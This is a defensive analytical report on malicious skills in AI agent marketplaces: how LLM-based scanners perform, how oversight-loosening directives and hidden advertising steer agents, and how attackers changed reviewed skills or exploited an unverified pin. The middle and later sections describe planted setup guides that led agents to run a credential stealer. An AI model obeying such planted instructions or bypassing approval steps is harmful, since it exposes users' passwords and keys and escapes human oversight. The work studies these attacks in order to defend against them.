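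Yang and colleagues found much the same when they traced 1,243 misses by LLM-based scanners. In about three-quarters of these, the scanner detected the malicious content but dismissed it or rated it too low to block the skill. In about a fifth, it detected nothing. Better instructions can fix some of these errors. When the researchers revised the prompt of skill-vetter, a reviewer that is itself an agent skill, its F1 score improved in eight of nine tests, by up to 0.227.

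When Etteib and colleagues scanned their 134,934 marketplace skills, Locate-and-Judge sent DeepSeek an average of 660 tokens per skill, at an estimated total cost of $34. Sending every skill in full would take 1,878 tokens per skill and cost about $76. The saving is useful but well short of the "order-of-magnitude" reduction described in the paper's summary.

Judging selected passages instead of the full text also seems to have improved detection. Of the 131 confirmed malicious skills found by the two methods combined, Locate-and-Judge flagged 109 and the full reading 81. The difference was largest for the 82 that posed as benign, of which Locate-and-Judge caught 68 and the full reading 37. The researchers think pages of harmless documentation distract the model from a short malicious passage. These figures don't measure true recall, since both methods may have missed other malicious skills.

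In this scan, Locate-and-Judge missed 22 of the 131, mainly for a different reason. In 13 of the 22, the software had failed to separate a one-line installation command from the text around it, so the command wasn't ranked properly. A better judge wouldn't have helped in those cases.

The paper reports 83% precision for the detector, but people confirmed only 131 of the 359 flagged skills they reviewed as attacks on the user or agent. The 83% is 131 divided by 158, a total that excludes offensive tools and disputed skills. With all 359 skills included, precision would be 36% if none of the excluded skills were malicious and 92% if all of them were. For a moderator who has to read every flagged skill, the clearest figure is the 36% that were confirmed attacks.

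### Skills from unfamiliar sources

Classifiers for browser extensions did well in the laboratory but much worse on newer extensions, and simple classifiers for skills have a similar problem. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from eleven public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign ones. The researchers trained three classifiers that use only the frequency of words or letter sequences. When the training and test skills came from the same collections, the best classifier flagged 9% of benign skills. On collections not used in training, it still caught 96% of malicious skills but flagged 62% of benign ones. It had apparently learned to classify unfamiliar writing styles as malicious.

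Wang and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the unfamiliar collections without an LLM. Two flagged at most about 1% of benign skills, but one caught only 2.5% of malicious skills and the other caught none. The third caught 25% of malicious skills but flagged half of the benign ones.

LLM reviewers should work better across different collections, because they don't learn what malware looks like from just one. Yang and colleagues' results largely support this. Across seven collections, most LLM-based scanners had F1 scores between 0.8 and 1.0, while the scores of scanners with only fixed rules varied much more. The LLM-based scanners did worst on the two collections of real marketplace skills. On one of these, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another.

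That collection was unusually hard. It contains the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked the labels and agreed that 95 were malicious, but they reclassified 34 as benign and judged the other 28 either risky without bad intent or impossible to settle. One team of experts had therefore already judged every benign skill in this part of the test to be malicious. If Yang and colleagues are right, the base rate of malicious skills in the original study falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%.

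*MalSkillBench* is larger, with 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated by an LLM and then tested in a sandbox. Its 4,000 benign skills are among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Three LLM-based scanners did well at catching malware but raised many false alarms.

| Scanner | Model | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 937 (23%) |
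| Cisco Skill Scanner | GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 1,465 (37%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 mini | 86.6% | 620 (16%) |

Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of attacks written purely as instructions, while Cisco's dropped to 83% and AI-Infra-Guard to 75%. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that the best of these scanners "collapses" on such attacks.

The choice of test skills can reverse a ranking. VirusTotal caught 22% of all the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* and AI-Infra-Guard caught 87%, but on the 703 real ones, VirusTotal caught 88% and AI-Infra-Guard caught 74%. VirusTotal did better on the real skills because most of them use the same fake-requirement trick to deliver known malware. Many of the real skills are also duplicates, and only 193 of the 703 were left after Yang and colleagues removed them.

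### From 60 benign skills to a whole marketplace

The full pipeline that Truong-Le and colleagues built raised only five false alarms, but it had only 60 benign skills to judge. ClawHub had 67,453 skills in May 2026, of which its own reviewer called 206 malicious. Suppose for the sake of argument that those 206 are the only malicious ones and that the pipeline performs as it did in the test:

- It catches 0.85 × 206, or about 175 malicious skills.
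- It wrongly flags 5/60 × 67,247, or about 5,600 benign skills.
- Its precision is 175 ÷ (175 + 5,600), or about 3%.

In the test, 93% of the pipeline's warnings were correct. If it made errors at the same rates on ClawHub, only 3% of its warnings would be correct, because about one in 330 skills there is malicious, compared with more than half in the test.

For half its warnings to be correct, the pipeline could wrongly flag at most 175 of the 67,247 benign skills. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.26%, roughly one thirty-second of the rate in the test. The same calculation gives similar results for other reviewers.

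| Reviewer | Recall in test | False-positive rate in test | False alarms on ClawHub | Precision on ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco with Qwen3:8B (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 85% | 66.7% | 44,800 | 0.4% |
| Sentry (*MalSkillBench*) | 98% | 23.4% | 15,800 | 1.3% |
| Full pipeline (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 85% | 8.3% | 5,600 | 3.0% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 6.3% | 4,200 | 4.3% |
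| SkillSieve (Hou and Yang) | 95% | 1.5% | 1,000 | 16% |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. With five errors in 60, the pipeline's true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 3% to 18%, which would put its precision from about 8% down to 1%. The 60 skills weren't a random sample of ClawHub, and the figure of 206 comes from an LLM that nobody has checked. The rows come from tests of different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers. To be reasonably sure that a reviewer's false-positive rate is below 0.26%, researchers would need it to clear about 1,150 randomly chosen benign skills without a mistake.

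A marketplace can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but it will then miss more malware. When Etteib and colleagues set Locate-and-Judge's threshold high enough to flag no benign skills in the laboratory, it caught only 11 of 21 malicious ones. In the marketplace scan, the 359 reviewed skills were about 0.27% of the total. If those were all the skills flagged, the false-positive rate was below 0.2%, even if every disputed skill was harmless. An LLM reviewer can therefore reach useful precision in a real marketplace, but it may then miss around half of the malware.

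*SkillScreen* (2026) reports that when the threshold was set low enough to catch 99% of malicious skills, every LLM reviewer tested also flagged at least 87% of benign skills. This is partly because the models give coarse scores, which leave few thresholds to choose from.

### Models and costs

Scanning itself is cheap. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the average cost per skill ranged from $0.0004, for Cisco's scanner with the open model Qwen3.6, to $0.55, for AI-Infra-Guard with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At those prices, scanning all 67,453 skills on ClawHub once would cost between $27 and about $37,000. SkillSieve averages $0.006 per skill, or about $400 for the marketplace, because most skills never reach a paid model.

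Checking the warnings would probably cost more than running the model. The expert who checked flagged browser extensions for Pantelaios and Kapravelos needed about 15 minutes for each. At that speed, 5,600 false alarms would take 1,400 hours, most of a year's work for one person, and new skills and updates would keep producing more. A slightly lower false-positive rate could therefore save a marketplace more money than a much cheaper model would.

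A more expensive model doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6% of benign ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught 95% of malicious skills but flagged 31% of benign ones, and each review cost more than 400 times as much. In SkillSpector, however, GPT-5.4 had the best F1 of the three models Yang and colleagues tried, so a marketplace has to test each model with the scanner it plans to use.

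Other studies also found large differences between models. Hossain and colleagues tried four older open models on the same skills, and the models flagged between 35% and 95% of them. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) tested its detector with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The detector averaged 95.2% recall and 80.2% precision. About half of the skills in the test set seem to have been malicious, which implies that the detector flagged about a quarter of the benign ones.

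None of these studies used a current frontier model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, to judge skills, and there seems to be no public test of one on this task. Truong-Le and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, but only to try out skills in the sandbox. GPT-5.5 issues nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts, but there is no large set of human judgements to compare them with. Newer models may well be better at recognising malicious intent, so the published recall figures could already be too low. Their false-positive rates are harder to predict, since GPT-5.4 made one scanner flag harmless skills much more often.

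## Can a reviewer infer hidden intent from text that looks ordinary?

A better model should correct many of the mistakes that LLM reviewers make now, such as noticing a malicious passage and then dismissing it. But it still can't infer intent from the text alone when an honest publisher and a dishonest one would write the same words. In that case, the reviewer needs facts that aren't in the text or has to judge something other than intent.

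### One instruction in two skills

Suppose two publishers each offer a version of `meeting-minutes`, and both include an instruction to upload the finished minutes to the publisher's server. The first publisher describes the skill as "Writes minutes and stores them in our online archive, so that you can search them later." The second mentions only the minutes. The agent does the same thing in both cases, but only the first publisher's users knew about the upload when they chose the skill.

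Besides being disclosed, the upload must serve the skill's purpose. An archive needs the minutes but not the user's address book, even if the listing mentions both. The user must also have the authority to agree to the upload. A manager who takes minutes at a disciplinary hearing may have no right to send a colleague's words to an outside company, however clearly the listing describes it.

A reviewer who reads both packages can tell what each listing discloses and whether the upload fits the advertised purpose. The reviewer can't tell from the text whether the second publisher left the upload out of its listing on purpose, or whether the first publisher is selling the minutes it openly collects. The reviewer also can't tell whether the user has authority, because that depends on a meeting that hasn't happened yet.

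Computer security has had this problem for decades. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen describes a virus that spreads through a computer and compresses other programs to save space. Because the virus always asks permission first, Cohen doesn't count it as a Trojan horse, a program that hides a harmful function behind a useful one. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans describes a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the computer's owner wanted, or software the user knowingly accepted as part of a trade-off.

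### Text that loosens human oversight

An instruction to act without asking can also be convenient or dangerous. To find out how many skills contain instructions that loosen oversight in this way, Sanko and Tian labelled 2,097 passages with help from an LLM and trained a detector on most of them. The detector found at least one such instruction in 5.8% of the 1.53 million skills.

The true share is probably higher, because the detector examined only passages that matched a list of typical phrases. A check of 250 random skills suggested that the list captures about a third of these directives, with a wide margin of error.

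Most of the directives seem to be there for convenience. They are more common in skills that run commands or install software, where waiting for approval is presumably most tedious, and Sanko and Tian saw no sign that the skills' authors meant harm. Such a directive is therefore weak evidence of malice. If 0.16% of these skills were malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues found in two marketplaces, fewer than 3% of the skills with a directive would be malicious, even if every malicious skill contained one.

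A reviewer can't always tell from the wording alone whether a passage loosens oversight. A phrase about acting without confirmation loosens oversight when it is a step in a workflow, but tightens it when it appears under the heading "Never".

Sanko and Tian then tested two open-source scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and SkillSpector, on 400 passages, 61 of which loosened oversight. Both scanners used GPT-5.4. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and rules for labelling passages, and asked it directly about oversight.

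| Method (all with GPT-5.4) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 15% | 39% | 0.21 |
| SkillSpector | 46% | 27% | 0.34 |
| Flagged by either scanner | 51% | 28% | 0.36 |
| Direct question about oversight | 61% | 71% | 0.65 |

The same model did much better when asked a direct question that was better suited to the task. The scanners look for attacks, and an instruction to skip a confirmation usually isn't one. They also flagged safeguards as risks. Almost a quarter of SkillSpector's flags were on passages that tightened oversight, such as a rule against overwriting files silently, compared with 4% of the flags from the direct question.

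With only 61 directives in the test, the difference in recall between SkillSpector and the direct question could partly be chance, but the difference in precision is too large for that. Cisco and Nvidia didn't build their scanners to find these directives, so the test shows that a clean result covers only what the scanner was built to detect, not that the scanners are bad at finding malware.

GPT-5.4 could usually judge a passage's effect on oversight from the passage and its surrounding text. But that text often contains no evidence of the publisher's motive, so wording the marketplace's question more carefully may not help as much with detecting hidden intent. Sanko and Tian therefore recommend that a flagged directive lead to a review rather than a verdict.

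### Steering an agent's recommendations

An extension can also work against its user without stealing anything, by influencing the agent's advice. For example, a travel skill might tell the agent to suggest one hotel chain first. The publisher may honestly prefer that chain, or the chain may be paying the publisher without the user's knowledge. The second would be a hidden intent, but the instruction could be identical in both cases.

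Ordinary businesses are already trying to influence AI assistants in secret. Microsoft (2026) examined links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to make an assistant remember a company favourably in future conversations. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products.

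The companies had hidden the prompts behind web buttons and links, many of which offered to summarise a page, so these cases don't show how common the practice is in skills. Microsoft didn't measure how often the prompts changed an assistant's advice. It compares them to adware, software that keeps promoting products without the user's informed consent. A reviewer could recognise most of these prompts, because they contain the company's name and an instruction to trust or recommend it.

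Other kinds of steering leave less evidence. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, 2026) looked for advertising in the tools that agents reach through MCP. They contacted 101,363 openly accessible servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). When they sent test queries, 226 servers returned advertisements among their results.

These advertisements were rare, and only 9.3% of the 6,499 that the researchers collected had an explicit sponsored label. The researchers also checked each one for five kinds of disclosure based on European and American rules, such as the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the advertisement, and 42.2% had none.

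A reviewer who read only what the servers publish about themselves, such as tool descriptions, would have missed many of these cases. Of the 226 servers that returned advertisements, 142 had confirmed signs of advertising in this published text. The researchers confirmed no such signs for the other 84, more than a third of the total.

Calling the tools reveals more, but the results depend on the query. When Pouryousef and colleagues kept a query's subject the same and changed only its purpose, for instance by adding an intent to buy, many tools returned substantially different advertisements. A reviewer who asked only general questions might miss the advertisements a shopper would see.

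Even the full results don't prove that anyone paid. About 65% of the links hid their destination, and the researchers could not verify payments from outside. Some operators seem to put commission links on products that would have appeared anyway, which may not change the user's choices. Others insert sponsored products, which can change what the agent recommends.

An honest label also reaches the user only if the model passes it on. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label for each advertisement, stating the advertiser, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The agent's software could display this label independently of the model's answer. A dishonest operator could omit the label, but the software could catch some omissions by looking for commission links in the same results.

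### Limits that no scanner can escape

Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. In this proof, a virus is a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself. The proof assumes an idealised general-purpose computer with unlimited memory, and shows that the existence of a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong would lead to a contradiction.

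Evans explains that similar results hold for almost any question about what a program will do. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger in their review of this work. A marketplace can't avoid the problem by asking whether a script does anything undisclosed instead of whether it is malicious, because that is also a question about what the script will do.

But the theorem doesn't establish how often a detector must be wrong. Evans points out that an imperfect detector could still be right nearly all the time. Cohen notes that a suitable detector can find any particular virus, and suggests accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. Marketplaces can also refuse packages they can't analyse, much as Google refuses extensions with deliberately unreadable code. That would exclude some honest publishers' packages, but those publishers could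 submit simpler ones.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters meant to block harmful prompts before a language model reads them. They proved that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. They assume that the filter can't see the model's internal workings and that it is possible to build time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing.

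A skill is also text that a model reads, so the result could apply to a skill reviewer. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

The difference in speed matters most for marketplaces. A chatbot's filter has to check every message quickly and with little compute, but a marketplace can review each version of a skill once for thousands of users. It can therefore use a slow reviewer that runs a model as powerful as the agent's, or the same model. The theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover such a reviewer.

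Ball and colleagues' objection to a filter as powerful as the model doesn't apply here. They argue that such a filter would make little sense because people could use it in place of the model they distrust, but the marketplace distrusts the skill, not the agent's model. The theorem is a better argument against letting checks that use very little compute clear most skills permanently, as SkillSieve's first stage does.

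The revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also covers filters that check a model's answers. Such filters can fail even when they have more computing power than the model. The proof assumes a kind of harm that appears only in the long term and that neither the filter nor the model can measure directly. The harm from some bad business advice might fit that description.

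These worst-case results show that a sufficiently clever attack could succeed under the stated assumptions, but not how many of the malicious skills people actually upload would get past a good reviewer.

### Judging disclosure instead of intent

Marketplaces probably don't need to prove intent. A marketplace can require a listing to describe everything important that the package does, and return any submission that doesn't comply. An honest publisher can usually fix the listing in a few minutes, but a publisher whose package steals from users would have to disclose the theft. A marketplace could also require publishers to declare payments for recommendations. It often couldn't verify those declarations, but if it learned of an undisclosed payment, it could remove the skill without arguing about motives.

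He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, tested this approach on 4,556 skills that contain code, and expressly did not attribute intent. Their tool finds security-relevant operations in the code and traces how data moves between them. GPT-5 then compares the result with SKILL.md.

A skill fails if its code uses something that no declared ability covers, such as a password. It also fails if the code makes a sensitive data transfer that the skill doesn't mention, such as from a private file to an outside server. The code may include details that a declared ability leaves out, so a skill that says it writes reports doesn't have to list the file names.

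Two people reviewed all the skills and found undisclosed behaviour in 428 of them (9.4%). The tool caught 413 of these and wrongly flagged 74 others, which gives a recall of 96.5%, a precision of 84.8% and a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. Most LLM reviewers that look for malice have much higher false-positive rates. About half of the cases it caught involved code that sent a password or key to an outside service without disclosing this. Many of these were probably careless omissions, but a user would still want to know about them.

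The prompt also affected results in a test on 300 skills. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.73 when it received only SKILL.md and the raw code, and 0.91 with a list of security categories and a map of the data flows.

The high precision depends partly on undisclosed behaviour being common. At a base rate of 0.16%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%. The human labels are also less reliable than they seem, because each reviewer inspected 4,556 skills in about nine working days, or roughly one minute per skill, and applied the same rules as the tool.

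A more serious weakness is that He and colleagues treat all of SKILL.md as the description. An instruction in SKILL.md to copy the user's e-mails to a stranger would count as declared, although a user who had read only the listing wouldn't know about it. They also excluded skills without code, which are the majority on ClawHub. Their method is therefore suited to code-level attacks and would miss many instruction-level ones.

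*SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares a skill's instructions and code with its stated purpose. The tool lists each operation on personal data, such as reading, saving or sending it. A language model then judges whether the purpose and the usual expectations for that kind of data justify the operation. One skill offered to let people "talk to" their Apple Health data but sent their health questions to a company that its description didn't name. A reviewer could establish this from the package without knowing the publisher's motives.

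However, the tool flagged at least one operation in 307 of the 563 skills that handled personal data (54.5%), too many for a marketplace to send back. Some of the flags look wrong, such as one on a skill for managing Zoom meetings that sent login details to Zoom, which such a skill can hardly avoid doing.

People don't fully agree on these questions either. Three annotators judged 311 operations from 21 skills. Pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time on average, but most operations were clearly appropriate, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 between two people and 0.35 between a person and the tool. The reviewer's task is easier when it leaves out intent, but it still requires judgement.

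*SkillConsist* (2026) defines a mismatch more strictly, also counting advertised functions that the skill lacks. Such missing functions matter less for theft, but they can lead an agent to choose the wrong skill.

Publishers can weaken any disclosure rule by writing vague descriptions, such as "manages your information", that could seem to cover almost anything. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues therefore add a rule that the description can't override. A skill must require the user's consent before sending passwords, highly sensitive data such as health records, or anything another person has said in confidence off the user's computer.

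Under that rule, even the openly advertised version of `meeting-minutes` would have to ask the user before uploading a colleague's confidential remarks. The user could then refuse, but the rule can't show whether the colleague would have agreed or what the publisher does with the minutes afterwards.

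## Does a skill stay the same after it has been reviewed?

A skill's text can change after a reviewer checks it, and an agent follows the text it finds when a user asks for help. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. For `meeting-minutes`, the gap could arise in much the same ways as for a browser extension. The publisher could release a new version, a web page that supplies the skill's template could change, or the GitHub account that holds the skill's files could pass to someone else.

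ClawHub hosts its skills' files, so it receives each new version and can scan it. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the command-line tool for skills.sh, an index, downloads skills directly from GitHub, so an index of this kind may not receive new versions. Red Hat (2026) warns that, without pinning or a check of the contents, reinstalling a Claude Code plug-in fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. One malicious change can therefore reach everyone who installs afterwards. Red Hat adds that a skill may call a command that runs a script, which then contacts an outside tool, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

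### Six clean days on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes an attacker who used this gap. The attacker set up a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's whole repository, including its genuine skills. Nobody had to approve the copies, because skills.sh has no submission step.

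| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a look-alike web domain and copies the repository |
| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installs of the copied skills, whose text is still the original |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills, which are eighth on the day's trending list |
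| 13 July | The attacker uploads a related package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software |
| 20 July | The attacker uploads a second package to PyPI |
| 30 July | The attacker adds another way for the malware to start |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove the skills, listings and repositories |

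An agent that followed the altered guide downloaded and ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and databases. The program then sent whatever it found to the attacker.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks after 11 July. The harmful instruction was in the setup guide, which an agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Some skills contained no such instruction but referred the agent to another skill that led to the guide. A reviewer who read one SKILL.md at a time could therefore have missed the attack even after the change.

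Zenity's researchers found the skills partly by luck, while looking for malware to discuss at a security conference. Vercel and GitHub acted within 12 hours of the report. But copies of the instructions may survive in other repositories and catalogues, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that people who had installed the skills must remove them by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages, which give a reviewer very little to examine and seemed to reserve names for later attacks.

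### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs across the Paperclip copies. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many victims there were, although TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put the install count in the same headline as the word "victims".

The marketplace counts installs rather than people, so repeated installations can raise the total. The 1.7 million figure is also the sum of the counts for several skills from the same repository. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each. The six skills have different functions, so such similar counts very likely mean that most installers were taking the whole set. By August several of the skills had counts near 300,000. If the set still had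 six skills, 1.7 million installs would be about 280,000 installations of the set, some of them probably repeats.

Not every installation led to a theft. Some took place before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. After that, the agent still had to open and follow the setup guide, or start the malware in one of the other ways the attacker had prepared. Some of the counted installs may also have come from automated systems, since one skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker copied the repository.

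The attacker's server delivered a working password stealer when Zenity ran the skills in a sandbox. Zenity advises people to treat a computer as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and otherwise to investigate.

### Hours on PyPI, weeks on skills.sh

Zenity contrasts the altered skills, which were still trending three weeks after the change, with the attacker's two PyPI packages. Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher reported the first package in under two hours, and the same researcher reported the second within an hour.

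This comparison involves only one attacker, and the uploads differed. The packages contained the password stealer itself, while the skills mainly contained instructions for getting it from elsewhere. The packages also seem to have been malicious from the start, whereas the skills changed after people had begun installing them. The faster response on PyPI could therefore reflect malware that was easier to detect as well as better monitoring.

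Downloads of a package can also continue after it has been reported. Zenity's timeline shows downloads of both packages until 26 July, 13 days after the first report, though some may have come from researchers or automated copying.

Skills flagged as malicious are supposed to disappear from the rankings on skills.sh, but these were on its trending list, so the site's outside auditors had apparently not flagged them. The auditors may have checked them only before 11 July, when the text was still harmless.

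The first PyPI package sent stolen data to the same server that the altered skills contacted. If Vercel had searched its listed skills for that server's address on 13 July, it could have found the altered ones 19 days before Zenity did. Skill marketplaces therefore need to follow malware reports about ordinary software too.

### AIR's demonstration with outside content

The attacker on skills.sh had to change the skills' own files. In June 2026 the security company AIR showed that this isn't always necessary.

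*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AIR published a skill through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and Nvidia, rated the skill safe. AIR then changed material on an outside website that the skill relied on. The new material collected users' e-mail addresses but was otherwise harmless. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

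*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the public traces on GitHub, including the submission, its review and the skill itself, which was still available on 23 September. These traces support AIR's account of how it got the skill listed, but they can't confirm AIR's figure of 26,000 agents that followed the skill.

AIR sells protection against malicious skills and plugins, so it benefits if the threat looks large. Its description of its June demonstration has also become more dramatic. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* said the company had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", although the demonstration had only collected addresses. AIR may mean that it could have done much more, which is plausible given the privileges skills usually have.

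The scanners' verdicts were reasonable for the files they checked, because the files contained no malware. Hoppe argues that an honest publisher could have written nearly all of the text. A scanner could have warned that the skill depended on outside material, but it couldn't have detected later changes to that material.

### Repositories open to takeover

A skill can also change because its publisher loses control of the repository. If a publisher renames a GitHub account, someone else may sometimes be able to claim the old address. An index that still points there would then send its users to a stranger's files. GitHub blocks this for repositories that are popular enough, but many that contain skills are small.

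Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 indexed skills that pointed to seven repositories open to this kind of takeover. Five of the repositories accounted for 77 skills on Skills.sh, and the other two for 44 on SkillsDirectory. The researchers reserved the vulnerable account names so nobody else could use them, and reported the problem to the marketplaces.

Few people would have been at risk, since the median vulnerable skill on Skills.sh had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. But the researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", because they had to register each test account by hand. Another 3,991 repositories behind Skills.sh listings no longer existed, and the study doesn't establish how many of those addresses a stranger could claim.

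AIR reports a much larger problem, with 925 skills already in use hijacked through their repositories and 134,000 agents affected. These are again the company's own figures, and "affected" could mean anything from having the skill installed to running the hijacker's code.

An attacker can also take over a skill by stealing its developer's login, without claiming an abandoned address. 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, describes a campaign that AIR made public on 26 November and named TrojanPony. The attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills, stole developers' credentials and then infected other software projects. The campaign affected 487 GitHub repositories, according to the report. An honest publisher's skill could therefore become malicious because the publisher had installed a malicious one.

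### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

Pinning is meant to keep an installation at the exact version that was reviewed. Each saved version of a repository has a 40-character identifier, called a commit hash. A marketplace can store the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent should install that version even if the publisher later changes the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation describes pinned plugins for its Copilot agent as immune to such changes.

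In September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plugins, packages that can include skills. Each of these coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that it had received that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

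AIR calls this a zero-click attack because the victim might not have to do anything. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin already installed. But the attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository, for example by publishing the plugin, stealing its maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned address.

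*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a simple repair, in which the agent compares what it received with the pin and stops if they don't match. AIR reported the flaw to the four vendors in June, three months before publishing it. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages.

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
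| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's public list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | No public entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR that it was retiring the product |

Only OpenAI said in its release notes that it had added the missing check. Anthropic's fix was available three months before the disclosure, but users who relied on its release notes to decide whether to update would not have known about it. Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw.

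AIR overstates some of this. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but Holzbauer and colleagues had described hijackable repositories in March. It also says in its headline that "millions of agents" were affected, but that is the number exposed to the flaw, whether or not criminals attacked them. AIR is right that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent does the downloading.

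### Which checks would have caught the changes

The attacker on skills.sh was much less patient than ShadyPanda, whose Clean Master extension was harmless for about five years before its malicious update. The copied skills had shown installs for only six days. An extension publisher has to get each update past Google, so a long clean record may be worth building, but a publisher on a skill index can change the files without submitting anything.

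The table compares three checks. The last column assumes that the marketplace pins a version it has reviewed properly and that the agent verifies the pin.

| Case | Scan before listing | Scan of each new version | Verified pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh campaign | No | Probably | Yes |
| AIR's demonstration | No | No | No |
| Repository takeover | No | Probably, if it comes before users download | Yes |
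| Plugin4Shell | No | No | Yes |

Comparing versions would have made the reviewer's job fairly easy in the skills.sh campaign. On 11 July the attacker added, in seven places, the same setup guide that told agents to download and run a program from an unfamiliar server. Existing scanners look for such instructions, but they would have had to scan the whole folder before approving the new version.

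A marketplace could also have become suspicious on 5 July, before the skills were harmful, because they were exact copies of a popular project's skills, uploaded from a new account with a similar name. Moreno and colleagues used a similar comparison to find copies of browser extensions that Google had removed. To catch cases like this one, the marketplace would have to compare new skills with reputable ones as well as removed ones, and many matches would be harmless because honest developers often copy GitHub repositories.

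Pinning would have protected people who stayed on a clean version, but anyone who pinned the skill after 11 July without reviewing it would have kept the malicious version. Pinning also delays legitimate fixes, because someone has to review each new version before moving the pin. Browser makers instead accept the risk of delivering a malicious update when they install extension updates automatically.

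An index could catch a takeover by recording who owns each repository and suspending the listing if the owner changes or the repository disappears. This resembles reviewing an extension again when its developer sells it. An ownership check wouldn't catch someone who had stolen the owner's login, so the index would still need to check the new files.

For Plugin4Shell, the agent needed to perform the missing check. The affected agents fetched plugins from repositories that publishers could still change after review. The Chrome Web Store avoids this particular problem because Google distributes the files it reviewed.

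AIR's demonstration is the hardest case, and it closely resembles the Alexa trip planner that researchers altered on their own server after Amazon had certified it. A marketplace that refused every skill containing an outside address would lose a large part of its catalogue. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 54.3% of ClawHub's skills contain at least one web address, even counting only those hosted in North America. Most of these addresses are probably ordinary links or services that the skills need.

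A more practical check would look for skills that direct an agent to follow instructions from an outside page. It would then identify who controls that page and inspect it repeatedly. If the page changed between inspections, the agent's software could still stop the attack by asking the user for approval before running anything installed from the page's instructions. That protection fails if the agent has already accepted an instruction to proceed without approval.

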